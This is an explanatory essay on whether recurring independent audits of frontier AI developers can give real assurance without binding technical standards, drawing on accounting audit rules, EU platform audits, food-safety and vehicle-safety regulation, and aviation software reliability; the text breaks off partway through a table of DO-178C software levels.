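# Whether periodic audits can assure AI systems without binding technical standards

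## What audits, inspections and technical standards are

In an AI audit, a qualified outsider examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, compares evidence with stated criteria, and reports a conclusion. Governments and AI companies have begun to rely on such audits for the most capable systems. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, so they may well hire auditors before those standards exist. The pledge is voluntary, and the National Law Review pointed out that it contains no detailed technical standards on what an auditor must test. No binding standard specifies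 this either. It is an open question whether recurring audits can still give the public good grounds for confidence in these systems, and the answer depends a good deal on how one defines an audit and a standard.

### Ways of checking a lift

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about a system or company is true, given to people who cannot check the claim themselves. For example, passengers in an office lift rely on the claim that its brake will hold a full cabin, but they cannot enter the machine room to test it. Someone else has to check for them, and there are several ways to do so, which people often confuse in ordinary speech.

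A test measures one property of one item by a set procedure. For example, a technician can load a lift cabin to a quarter above its rated weight and see whether the brake holds. In AI the usual word is evaluation, which means a test or measurement of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find security holes in software or how often it deceives its user. An inspection is a direct look at a product, site or process at one moment, usually by or for an authority. A city inspector, for instance, opens the lift's machine room, examines the brake linings and writes down what she finds.

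An audit draws on a wider range of evidence than a test or an inspection. The auditor starts from written criteria, perhaps the manufacturer's manual and the maintenance contract, and gathers relevant evidence: two years of service logs, the technicians' training records, interviews, and a look at some of the lifts. Test results and inspection reports can also be evidence. Each method can miss problems that another would find. An inspector will spot a worn brake lining that is missing from the paperwork, but she will probably not discover that a technician has been signing the log without visiting the building. An auditor might discover this by comparing the log with the technician's travel claims.

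Evaluations of AI models have a similar limit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the leading AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and argue that even rigorous evaluations of a model cannot settle all of a company's safety claims. They write that risk also comes from the company's hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it to outsiders.

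The reference glossary for all this is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), from two of the main bodies that write international standards. It defines an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far the object fulfils "specified requirements". A note adds that the requirements have to come before the audit, so that the auditor can obtain the relevant information. But the bar for a requirement is low. It is a need or expectation that someone has stated, in detailed or in general terms, and a company's published promise would clear that bar. On these definitions an auditor can do without a binding standard but cannot do without criteria. (The glossary also uses "inspection" more broadly than most people do, for any examination that ends in a judgement of conformity, whoever carries it out.)

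Certification is a statement that may follow an audit, a test or an inspection. ISO/IEC defines it as a statement by an independent third party that the object has fulfilled the requirements. When the maker issues the statement, the glossary's term is "declaration", though American car makers call it self-certification. Many audits end without a certificate, because an audit establishes how far a company meets the requirements, and the company may meet only most of them. A certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own. The glossary puts a consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control in the same class as the company's own staff, so hiring someone from outside does not by itself make a check independent.

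The same glossary distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that something is plausibly fit for a particular future use. An auditor can verify that the maintenance company tested the brake in March, but can confirm only that the lift will plausibly cope with a new tenant who moves heavy machinery. AI companies claim both that they ran the tests they had promised and that the model is safe to release. Most readers of an audit report will want to know whether the model is safe, and verifying that the tests were run doesn't establish that.

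### Design rules, performance rules and process rules

A technical standard is a written requirement for a product or process, specific enough that two competent checkers would agree on whether it is met. A requirement that a car stop within 70 metres from 100 km/h is specific enough, but a requirement that its brakes be safe is not.

Standards come in three kinds. A design rule prescribes a part or method, such as a specific brake fluid or a minimum number of steel ropes to hold an elevator cabin. A performance rule prescribes a result, such as a stopping distance, and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. A process rule requires the company to have a safety plan and follow it.

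Process rules got much less attention from scholars than the other two until Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, set out a general account of them. They sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which the regulator steps in. A design rule applies while the company acts, a performance rule applies to what comes out at the end, and a process rule applies while the company plans. (Their own terms are technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation.)

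One of their main examples is meat. American inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does little to detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Each plant lists what could contaminate the food at every stage after it arrives. It then identifies the critical control points, which are the steps, such as cooking, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each. It writes down how and how often it will check those limits and what it will do when a batch falls outside them, and it keeps records of all this. Government inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the plant chooses the limits itself and does not need approval in advance.

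Only part of that seems to be a technical standard in the strict sense. Two inspectors would agree on whether the plan names a limit for every critical control point, but they might well disagree on whether each limit is right. Coglianese and Lazer recognise the problem, and count ambiguity over what "good management" means among the reasons process rules entangle government and companies more than other rules do.

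Process rules also differ in how much they require once a plan exists. A 1992 rule on hazardous chemicals from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires firms to analyse what could go wrong in each process, certify their operating procedures every year and have their compliance audited every three years. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires far less. Large users must draw up a plan to reduce their use, and a state-authorised planner must certify it, but the firm need not carry it out and the public cannot read it. Both laws are binding and outsiders can check compliance with both, but a Massachusetts firm could comply fully without using any less of the chemical.

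According to Coglianese and Lazer, which kind of rule a government should choose depends mainly on two conditions. Performance rules work if the government can measure the result at reasonable cost, because each firm can then find its own cheapest way to achieve it. Design rules work if firms are similar and their technology is stable, because one prescription then suits them all. The case for process rules is strongest where neither condition holds.

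Frontier AI looks like such a case. Nobody has an easy, agreed way to measure how much a given model adds to the risk of catastrophe. The technology also changes within months, which counts against design rules just as differences between firms do, even though the leading developers are few and build their models in broadly similar ways. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than a rule on how to build a model.

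This argument rests partly on the weakness of the alternatives. Coglianese and Lazer write that the benefits remain potential until the regulator finds a way to make firms take public goals seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out. Two years later, Coglianese and Nash (2005) were more cautious in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They thought such strategies deserved more use but were unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them.

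### Binding and specific are separate properties

A binding standard is a technical standard that the law obliges a company to meet. A rule can be specific without being binding, or the reverse. For example, an industry standard for screw threads can set every dimension to a fraction of a millimetre and still be optional, while the legal duty to take reasonable care binds practically every company but specifies almost nothing. A company's statement that "we develop AI responsibly" is neither specific nor binding, whereas a stopping distance set by statute is both.

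Trade law uses different terms. UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a teaching text on the World Trade Organization agreement of that name, lists mandatory product regulations, voluntary product standards, and procedures for checking conformity with either as separate items. The US International Trade Administration likewise describes compliance with standards under that agreement as voluntary. A trade lawyer would therefore call a binding standard a "technical regulation". Commercial pressure can make a voluntary standard hard to avoid, for example if every large customer insists on it, but a company that later stops complying has broken no law.

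Recurring independent audits are separate from binding standards. Some fields have both, some have only standards, some have only audits, and some have neither.

| | Recurring independent audit | No recurring independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Binding technical standard | Aircraft: the law sets detailed airworthiness requirements, and outside checkers return to makers and airlines again and again to compare their work with those requirements. | US cars: the maker itself declares that a car meets the federal safety standards, and the authority tests samples afterwards. |
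| No binding technical standard | Audits against a company's own promises: an outside auditor returns at intervals and compares what the company does with what it said it would do. | Most software: the publisher decides what is good enough and releases the product without any outside check. |

As things stand, the auditors the AI companies have agreed to hire will check whether those companies keep their own promises. If a law later set technical standards, the auditors' work would resemble auditing aircraft makers.

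Real arrangements don't always fit the table's categories. Under HACCP, for example, the law requires a meat plant to have a plan and to stay within the limits the plant sets in it. Legislators could bind AI companies in the same way without writing any technical requirements. One could call the result either a binding standard or a legally enforceable promise, and people who disagree about whether AI "has standards" are sometimes only disagreeing about which term to use.

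### What an audit of a frontier developer would examine

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them. Brundage and colleagues include systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, because newer ones have overtaken it.

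A safety framework is a frontier developer's own published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. In it, the company typically specifies the dangerous capabilities it will test for, the test results that would be cause for alarm, and the safeguards it will then apply. It is much like a HACCP plan, since in both the company picks the hazards and sets the limits.

Brundage and colleagues describe a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Verifying a claim requires only that the developer has made one, but before an auditor can evaluate practices, someone has to choose the standards if none are binding.

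An audit's value therefore depends largely on what the auditor measures against, which may be a law, a voluntary standard, an industry norm or the company's own statements. How often the auditor returns matters too. A lift brake wears out over years, but a developer can alter a model in an afternoon, so an audit interval that suits the lift may be useless for the model. It also matters who may do the audit, including how competent and independent they are and who pays them. Finally, a company has a reason to fix what the auditor finds if it needs a clean audit to sell its product or buy insurance, but it may have very little reason if it can ignore the report.

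## What an auditor measures against when no standard binds

Without criteria, an auditor of an AI developer could report that forty people work on safety and that they tested the latest model for nine days, but not whether this was enough. If no binding standard exists, she can take her criteria from the company's own promises, a private industry standard, general legal terms such as "reasonable", or her own judgement, and the meaning of a clean report depends on which she uses.

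### Which criteria are good enough

Accountants met this problem well before AI companies did, because clients also ask them to audit things like environmental records. Their rules for such work are in the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote for audits of anything other than past financial results. Unless a law forces her to, an auditor who follows these rules may not take on a job as an assurance engagement if the criteria are unsuitable. Suitable criteria have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The board also rules out vague descriptions of expectations, and that disposes of a good many public statements about AI safety. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points out that nobody can audit the claim that a system is fair. An auditor can, however, check whether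 a hiring system selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance. (Brown writes for BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits.)

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon, and proposes as a criterion that the chatbot refuse at least 99% of 500 dangerous requests written by the company. A relevant criterion produces information that helps the report's readers make a decision. The refusal rate probably meets that test, though a government deciding whether to allow a release would learn more from a trial of how far a determined amateur gets with the chatbot's help. Completeness is harder to achieve because the criteria must cover everything likely to change the readers' decision, and 500 plainly worded requests leave out users who disguise what they want and thieves who copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

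A criterion is reliable if different auditors would get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the criterion would have to specify how many times to ask each question and what counts as a refusal. Brown lists sufficient sample size among the field's unsettled questions. A neutral criterion does not bias the result. This one would if the company had trained the chatbot on the same 500 requests. The criterion does best on understandability, since most people can follow "99% of 500 requests" without the page of explanation that "remains in risk tier 3" would need.

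The board presumes that criteria are suitable if they are set out in law or issued by a recognised expert body through a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. Criteria designed for a single audit get no such presumption, and they are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead its readers. The board also views an audit more favourably if its readers helped choose the criteria. Brown writes that most criteria for AI are still designed for individual audits, so each auditor has to judge whether they are suitable.

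### Promises, strict and lax

The easiest criteria to find are in the developer's own safety framework. A clean report against those criteria means the company did what it said it would do. That is worth knowing, but a company can earn a clean report by promising little.

| | Strict | Lax |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Test every version before any staff outside the test team use it. Hold back a version that completes more than 2 of 20 trial cyberattacks. | Test major new models before public release. Hold back a model that completes more than 15 of 20 trial cyberattacks. |
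| What happened | Twelve versions. Staff began to use one of them two days before its tests ended. No version completed more than 1 attack. | One major model, which completed 14 attacks and went on sale. Eleven smaller updates went out with no tests. |
| Auditor's finding | One broken promise | No broken promises |

The auditor has to record that Strict broke a promise, but she has nothing to record against Lax. She may decide that a two-day slip is immaterial, meaning too small to matter, and give both companies clean reports. At best, then, Strict gets the same result as a company whose model completes at least 14 times as many attacks. When Strict's managers plan the next year, they can slow down every release so that staff wait for the tests, or they can delete the words about staff from the framework, which takes no effort.

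Under ISAE 3000, the auditor might turn Lax away because a limit of 15 attacks would mislead the public about what "safe" means. But to say so, she needs her own view of how many attacks are too many, whereas a technical standard would have given her that number. Brundage and colleagues would let her form such a view by defining metrics and criteria herself, instead of only validating the ones a company has picked. The standards they have in mind also include industry best practice, so she could catch Lax if that practice were written down and stricter than Lax's framework.

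### What an industry standard leaves out

A private industry standard at least lets the auditor measure Strict and Lax against the same thing. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk management and records. Brown thinks certification is valuable, but only as evidence that a company has the right kind of management system. Certification does not show how any particular AI system behaves, and a company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results.

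An industry's auditors will probably leave out whatever its standard leaves out, and people can die as a result. On 25 July 2011 an auditor spent about four hours at Jensen Farms' cantaloupe packing plant in Colorado and gave it 96%, a "superior" rating. By 2 September the state's health department had linked seven cases of listeria, a bacterial infection, to people who had eaten cantaloupe. On 10 September the US Food and Drug Administration inspected the plant unannounced and found the bacterium in 13 of 39 samples. By the following January, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012), 146 people in 28 states had caught the infection and 30 had died.

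The auditor wrote on the front page of his report that the plant put no antimicrobial, such as chlorine, in its wash water, but he took off no points for it. The FDA later named the lack of an antimicrobial as a probable cause of the contamination. The FDA had no regulation on cantaloupe processing, only draft guidance from 2009. Jensen Farms had hired Primus Labs, a large auditing firm whose policy was to deduct points for breaches of FDA regulations but not for ignoring FDA guidance. The president of the subcontractor that did the audit told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions". Primus's president said that the firm compared clients with the industry's baseline and did not push them towards best practice. In each of the three years before the outbreak, between 97.5% and 98.7% of Primus's audits ended in a pass.

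The plant scored 95% in August 2010, when it still used chlorine, and 96% after it stopped using it.

The lack of a binding standard does not explain all of this, because Primus could have made the FDA's written guidance a criterion and chose not to. FDA officials thought that the farm would probably have prevented the outbreak by following that guidance. A regulation would have taken the choice away from Primus, but so would a supermarket that insisted on the guidance. Supermarkets could also have required auditors to swab the facilities for bacteria, and after the outbreak Primus expected buyers to start doing so. In the terms of ISAE 3000, the criteria were incomplete. A clean report against an industry standard means that a company has reached the level its industry has settled on, and it tells readers little unless they know how high that level is.

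### What counts as "reasonable"

Laws often set duties in general words, requiring a company to take "reasonable" measures, keep "adequate" records or answer complaints in a "timely" way. ISAE 3000 initially presumes that such words are suitable criteria because they come from a law, but two auditors may well disagree about whether a company has complied. Somebody has to turn the words into requirements an auditor can check. If the company does it, the audit becomes another audit of the company's own promises. If the auditor does it, a clean report means that one auditor was satisfied, and another might not have been. An auditor's judgement can still be valuable, because nobody can list every danger in advance. An auditor free to use his own judgement could have marked Jensen Farms down for the wash water.

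The European Union has been running what amounts to a trial of both. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must hire and pay an independent auditor every year. The auditor concludes whether the platform complied with each duty. The conclusion can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and unless it is positive she must recommend how to comply. She also checks any promises that the platform has made under voluntary codes of conduct. The required level is reasonable assurance, the higher of the two in ISAE 3000, at which the auditor gives a positive opinion of her own. (At the lower level she reports only whether anything has led her to think that the claim is wrong.)

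Some of the duties are precise, such as keeping the documents behind a platform's yearly risk assessment. Others are very open. A platform must identify the "systemic" risks that its service creates for areas such as civic discourse and public health, and the auditor must analyse whether the platform's countermeasures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The European Commission's detailed rules left much of the method to the auditors. Zornetta (2026) objects in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that the rules do not define a material error or specify how large a sample should be, and that in practice they let companies set their own benchmarks.

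The first 19 audit reports, published in late 2024, showed that most auditors had let their clients define the law's unclear terms. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting firms, had done 17 of the audits. For Facebook, EY copied the text of each duty as its criterion and added "management's definition" of the unclear words where Facebook had one. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no place in that report where EY interpreted the law itself or explained why one of Facebook's definitions was not good enough. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out legal interpretation. The law also obliges platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after a user chose it. EY had not worked out what a real choice would require, and it did not raise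 the issue. All three firms declined to give any opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms.

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), relied more on its own judgement. It ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions to see whether they were in plain language. It also gave the round's only negative conclusions on systemic risk. X has a policy of leaving more borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, and it had treated this purely as a safeguard. FTI expected X to assess the policy as a possible source of risk too.

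X may have received the worst audit results because it complied least or because its auditor, FTI, was the strictest. Holznagel allows for both explanations, and the reports don't show which is right because each platform had only one auditor. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X then refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO followed an industry group's guidance and gave no conclusion on duties where the Commission was already investigating X. Auditors had also withheld such conclusions for four other platforms in the first round, a practice for which Holznagel sees no legal basis. So the negative conclusions disappeared even though X had refused to make the changes FTI wanted.

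Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, complains that without clear standards an audit is only as good as the firm that does it and that firm's definitions of the key terms. Holznagel, who is less troubled by disagreement, compares auditors to courts of first instance, which often differ about a new law, and thinks competing readings would help people reach a consensus on what it requires. But this only works if auditors commit to a reading, and most had avoided doing so. Brown takes the audits as proof that the accountants' framework works at scale. In his account, the firms could handle questions about procedure, but almost nobody had criteria for how an algorithm should behave, so each firm made up its own from the wording of the law.

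KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round of audits. Positive conclusions on individual duties rose from 72% in the first round to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Some of this is probably real progress, but KPMG audits some of these platforms, four of the platforms were new, and X had changed its auditor. Some of the changes are also hard to believe. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the largest share of any platform, with the same auditor in both years. Part of that jump may come from the counting, because Wikipedia's auditor graded whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each grade to every duty within the article.

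The auditors' conclusions varied with the type of duty. For the duty to keep risk-assessment documents, 87% of conclusions were plainly positive. For the fairly concrete duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported, and to tell them how to appeal, 43% were negative. For the open-ended duty to reduce systemic risks, only 9% were negative and 30% were plainly positive, while the largest group, 43%, were positive with comments. Auditors seem to have passed or failed a platform when they had something definite to check, and otherwise mostly offered advice. The duties also differ in how hard they are to meet, so the wording of the law can't fully explain the variation.

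### Checking the work or checking the paperwork

*The Audit Society*, a 1997 book by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, anticipated much of the criticism of these audits. Power wrote mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. An auditor cannot watch a hospital's surgeons for a year, and she might not know what to look for if she could. So she checks the hospital's own system for monitoring quality, which Power called the control of control. The hospital then puts its effort into whatever makes that system easy to inspect, such as written procedures, targets and sign-off sheets.

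Power thought that this could go wrong in two ways. In some organisations, a separate office handles the paperwork and the real work carries on as before. In others, staff start to work for the sake of the record. Either way, the public takes comfort from a good report but learns little from it about the surgery. After a scandal, people tend to demand more audits.

The cantaloupe audit partly fits this description. The auditor faulted the plant for misplaced stickers on pest-control devices and for employees who had not signed a promise to follow the hygiene policies, but he did not mark it down for its untreated wash water. However, he also listed physical faults, such as a lack of hot water for washing hands, which he counted as more serious.

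Albert found a clearer case in the first round of platform audits. On systemic risk, the auditors mostly checked that a platform had documented a process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. The law also requires a new assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. In at least three audits, the auditors advised the platform to write a clearer policy on when to do one. They would have had to decide what "critical" means to say that a particular launch should have had an assessment.

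Some of the evidence counts against Power's thesis. Zornetta found that auditors more often examined samples of outcomes, such as individual decisions to remove a post, than relied on a platform's internal controls. They still depended heavily on the platforms' own documents, and she saw few signs of independent testing. In the second round, according to KPMG, auditors sometimes examined outcomes because the controls were missing or too weak to rely on. If Power is right, auditors should examine fewer individual decisions as the controls improve, so later rounds will fairly test his thesis.

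Even an audit of paperwork can catch a false statement, and this is the main reply to Power. According to Zornetta, the first-round auditors found material inaccuracies in the published disclosures of nearly all the platforms. The law already required the platforms to publish this information, and they knew an auditor would check it. X told FTI it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce the assessment when FTI asked. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*, quotes a Commission official who called the first round by and large a success and said many companies were already correcting themselves, though the Commission has an interest in its own scheme.

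Audits can also make promises comparable. Outsiders now know that Facebook considers a decision on a user's complaint "timely" if it comes within 72 hours. They also know that Facebook considers a user to post illegal content "frequently" after seven violations in a year, and that the penalty starts with a 24-hour block. Holznagel could criticize this threshold as surprisingly friendly to offenders only because the audit report contained the definition. New York City's bias audits of hiring software have a similar use, since employers must publish the resulting ratios even though the law sets no pass mark.

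The same remedy would help with Strict and Lax. ISAE 3000 already requires that readers have access to the criteria, and if the auditor printed each company's limit beside her conclusion, readers could see that Strict's limit is 2 attacks and Lax's is 15. Some supporters of audits expect such comparisons to lead to common standards. In the meantime, readers would have to decide for themselves whether 15 attacks out of 20 is too many, and most have no good way to judge.

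## What binding technical standards achieve, and where they fail

A binding standard settles such questions once, for every company and every customer. In the United States, Standard No. 135 makes the 70-metre stopping distance law, so car buyers there don't have to work out whether 85 metres is short enough. Cars also help show how well such standards work, because governments have tried both binding standards for new cars and compulsory inspections every year or two for cars already on the road.

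### The American car standards

Congress passed the law behind the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards in 1966, and the first standards took effect in January 1968. Most are performance rules. The roof of an ordinary car, for instance, must bear three times the car's weight without caving in by more than 127 millimetres.

Carmakers certify their own cars and don't need official approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, buys some cars from dealers and has laboratories repeat the tests. If a car fails, the maker has to recall the model, which means telling the owners and fixing the fault for free. The maker must also recall cars with a dangerous defect that no standard mentions, and most recalls are for such defects. So even after half a century of standard-writing, much of car safety still depends on a general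 duty not to sell dangerous cars.

In NHTSA's latest analysis, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimate that the technologies covered by the standards saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019, including 40,099 in 2019 alone. They put the benefits in 2019 at about 23 times the costs, counting lost quality of life as well as money.

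NHTSA uses a model to estimate how many lives safety technologies save, because nobody can count deaths that did not happen. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), Kahane illustrates the method with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology. NHTSA had compared crash records for car models built just before and just after makers introduced energy-absorbing steering columns, and found that the columns cut such deaths by 12.1%, which leaves 879. Seat belts with a shoulder strap cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and air bags cut that by another 25.3%, to 381. The model reverses this calculation. It starts from 381 actual deaths in modern cars, removes the effect of the air bags, then the belts, then the steering column, and estimates that 1,000 drivers would have died without the three technologies, which therefore saved 619 lives.

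The method is reasonable, but the headline figure needs some trimming before anyone credits it to binding standards. Makers fitted some of the technologies without being forced to. Simons and colleagues therefore attribute 552,174 of the lives, or 64%, to the standards and the rest to voluntary adoption, a split that depends on assumptions about what makers would have done without a rule. (The agency's own press release, NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000.)

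Seat belts saved 457,578 lives, more than half of the total, according to *Seat belts*, a page by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Fewer than 15% of people wore one in 1983, and lives saved rose most steeply between 1984 and 1988, when states began to require people to buckle up. The standard put belts in cars, but most of the benefit depended on separate laws that made drivers wear them.

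The model also assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks, but a 2003 study of seat-belt laws by Cohen and Einav did not find that the laws made people drive more carelessly. NHTSA concedes, in a statement quoted by Jensen of the news site FairWarning, that no database could yield exact counts of lives saved. Still, the estimate would have to be far too high for the standards' costs to exceed their benefits.

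A technical standard can also save lives without legal force. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) runs its own crash tests and publishes a rating for each model, which carmakers are free to ignore. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* estimates that improvements made in response to the ratings saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The institute is assessing its own program, but the estimate is plausible because carmakers advertise good ratings and buyers look them up. The ratings depend on a precise test that is the same for every car, which audits against each company's own promises lack.

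### Inspecting cars every year

Massachusetts began regular vehicle inspections in 1926, four decades before the federal standards. Under the 1966 laws, states that did not require inspections could lose highway money. Congress let states decide for themselves again in 1976, and many dropped their programmes. New Jersey ended its safety inspections in August 2010 to save about $12 million a year, though it kept the emissions checks.

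In *It's No Accident* (2018), Hoagland and Woolley studied the effect of car inspections in New Jersey, which abolished them in 2010. They used federal records of fatal crashes from 2000 to 2015 in which a car failure played a part. Because neighbouring states had followed rather different trends, they compared New Jersey with a weighted average of states that had kept inspections, choosing the weights that best matched New Jersey before 2010. For yearly deaths from car failure, the weights were about 41% Massachusetts, 32% Virginia and 26% Rhode Island. After 2010, New Jersey did no worse than this average. They then repeated the comparison for each of the other states, as if it had abolished inspections, and New Jersey's result did not stand out.

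This is careful work, but the numbers are small. The data include about 650 fatal crashes a year involving cars from New Jersey. If car failure played a part in 3% of them, as it did nationally, that makes about 20 a year, and a rise of a quarter would mean five more. Normal variation from year to year could easily hide a change of that size. The data also exclude crashes that caused injuries but no deaths.

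Other signs from New Jersey are mixed. The Record newspaper found that malfunctions accounted for about 2% of all crashes both before and after the change (Insurance Journal, 2014). A year later, it found that police were writing 39% more tickets for damaged windscreens and 10% more for worn tyres, but fewer for faulty brakes (Insurance Journal, *Car Safety Tickets on Rise in New Jersey*, 2015). About 31% of cars failed officials' roadside spot checks. The condition of cars may therefore have worsened slightly without causing more deaths, although the number of tickets also depends on how hard police look for defects.

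The best evidence is a randomised experiment in Norway that Stein Fosser reported in 1992. He assigned 46,000 cars to annual inspections for three years, 46,000 to a single inspection, and 112,000 to none. The inspected cars ended up in better condition, but all three groups had accidents at the same rate.

*Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries* (Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies that compared more inspection with less. One of these studies found a 9.1% lower crash rate among inspected cars between five and ten years old, though the researchers warned that the comparison might be distorted. The road safety charity iRAP says in its guide *Vehicle Roadworthiness* that research in developed countries has not shown that regular inspections reduce injury crashes. CITA, the inspection industry's own association, is more hopeful.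 Its *Relationship between vehicle defects checked in roadworthiness inspections and those identified in* (2025) accepts that the estimated benefit depends on the country and the method of analysis, and expects a larger benefit in developing countries.

The studies behind these two results measured different things, so they don't show that standards save hundreds of thousands of people and periodic checks save nobody. NHTSA's figure is the effect of having a technology in the car at all, compared with a car from 1960. The inspection studies measure how much a yearly check adds to cars that makers had already built to federal standards, and that police could still stop for bald tyres. Inspections also have less to gain, because they can only prevent crashes due to a defect, whereas a seat belt can help in almost any serious crash. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated with Driving a Vehicle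 with Timed-Out Inspection*, a Spanish study, cites estimates that vehicle factors contribute to between 3% and 19% of crashes in developed countries. NHTSA also based its estimate on a model of its own rules, while the Norwegian study had a control group.

Car inspectors also have criteria, such as a minimum tread depth. We can therefore learn little from their record about auditors who have no criteria, and we cannot use it to determine whether audits would work better or worse without them.

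Limited evidence suggests that checks are worth more when a product is new. Hoagland and Woolley note that earlier studies tended to find that vehicle inspections worked and later ones that they did not, and they cite a 1994 paper by Theodore Keeler, who thought the inspections had been effective into the late 1970s. The likely reason is that cars became more reliable. CITA's expectation for developing countries fits this pattern. If the pattern holds generally, the Norwegian result may be too pessimistic a guide to a technology as immature as AI. But the older studies also used cruder methods, which might explain the pattern just as well.

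### Why testing alone can't assure critical software

Brakes wear gradually, and an inspector can see the wear, but software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the first day and appear only with particular combinations of inputs, so a tester may run a program for months without trying the combination that reveals an important fault.

If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

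For the chatbot that refuses all of 500 dangerous requests, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate. After 3,000 refusals with no failures, the limit falls to 0.1%, which still allows up to a thousand successes if users send a million such requests. The rule also holds only if the test requests are a fair sample of what users will send, and plainly worded requests are not a fair sample.

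NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once per billion flight hours. This limit comes from past accident rates, when serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate among them, which gives about one per billion hours for each.

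By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure to show that software meets this target. With 10,000 copies running day and night, it would still take 34 years. If a fault turned up in year 20, fixing it would change the program, and the count would have to start again.

Butler and Finelli also ruled out the obvious workarounds. One is to track how failures become rarer as programmers remove faults and extrapolate the trend, but at such low failure rates the trend takes far too long to observe. A more promising idea is to have separate teams write two programs for the same job, so that the aircraft is in danger only if both fail together. If the two failed independently, each could fail about once in 32,000 hours, and the chance of both failing in the same hour would be about one in a billion. Testing a hundred copies at once could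 demonstrate that individual rate in about 40 days.

Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in 1986, when they ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that a particular pair of programs fails independently, one would have to test the pair for as long as the original single program.

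Tests can still establish that a failure happens less than once in a thousand or even a million uses, which is enough for many products. But for systems in which a single failure would be a disaster, confidence has to come at least partly from knowing how they were built.

### What aviation asks for instead

Aviation has a software standard called DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA and its European counterpart published in 2011. The law requires an aircraft's systems to be safe, but it does not require makers to follow DO-178C. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts the standard as one way to show that software is safe, and in practice nearly every maker uses it.

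The maker first works out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developers have to meet.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives | Of these, how many need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
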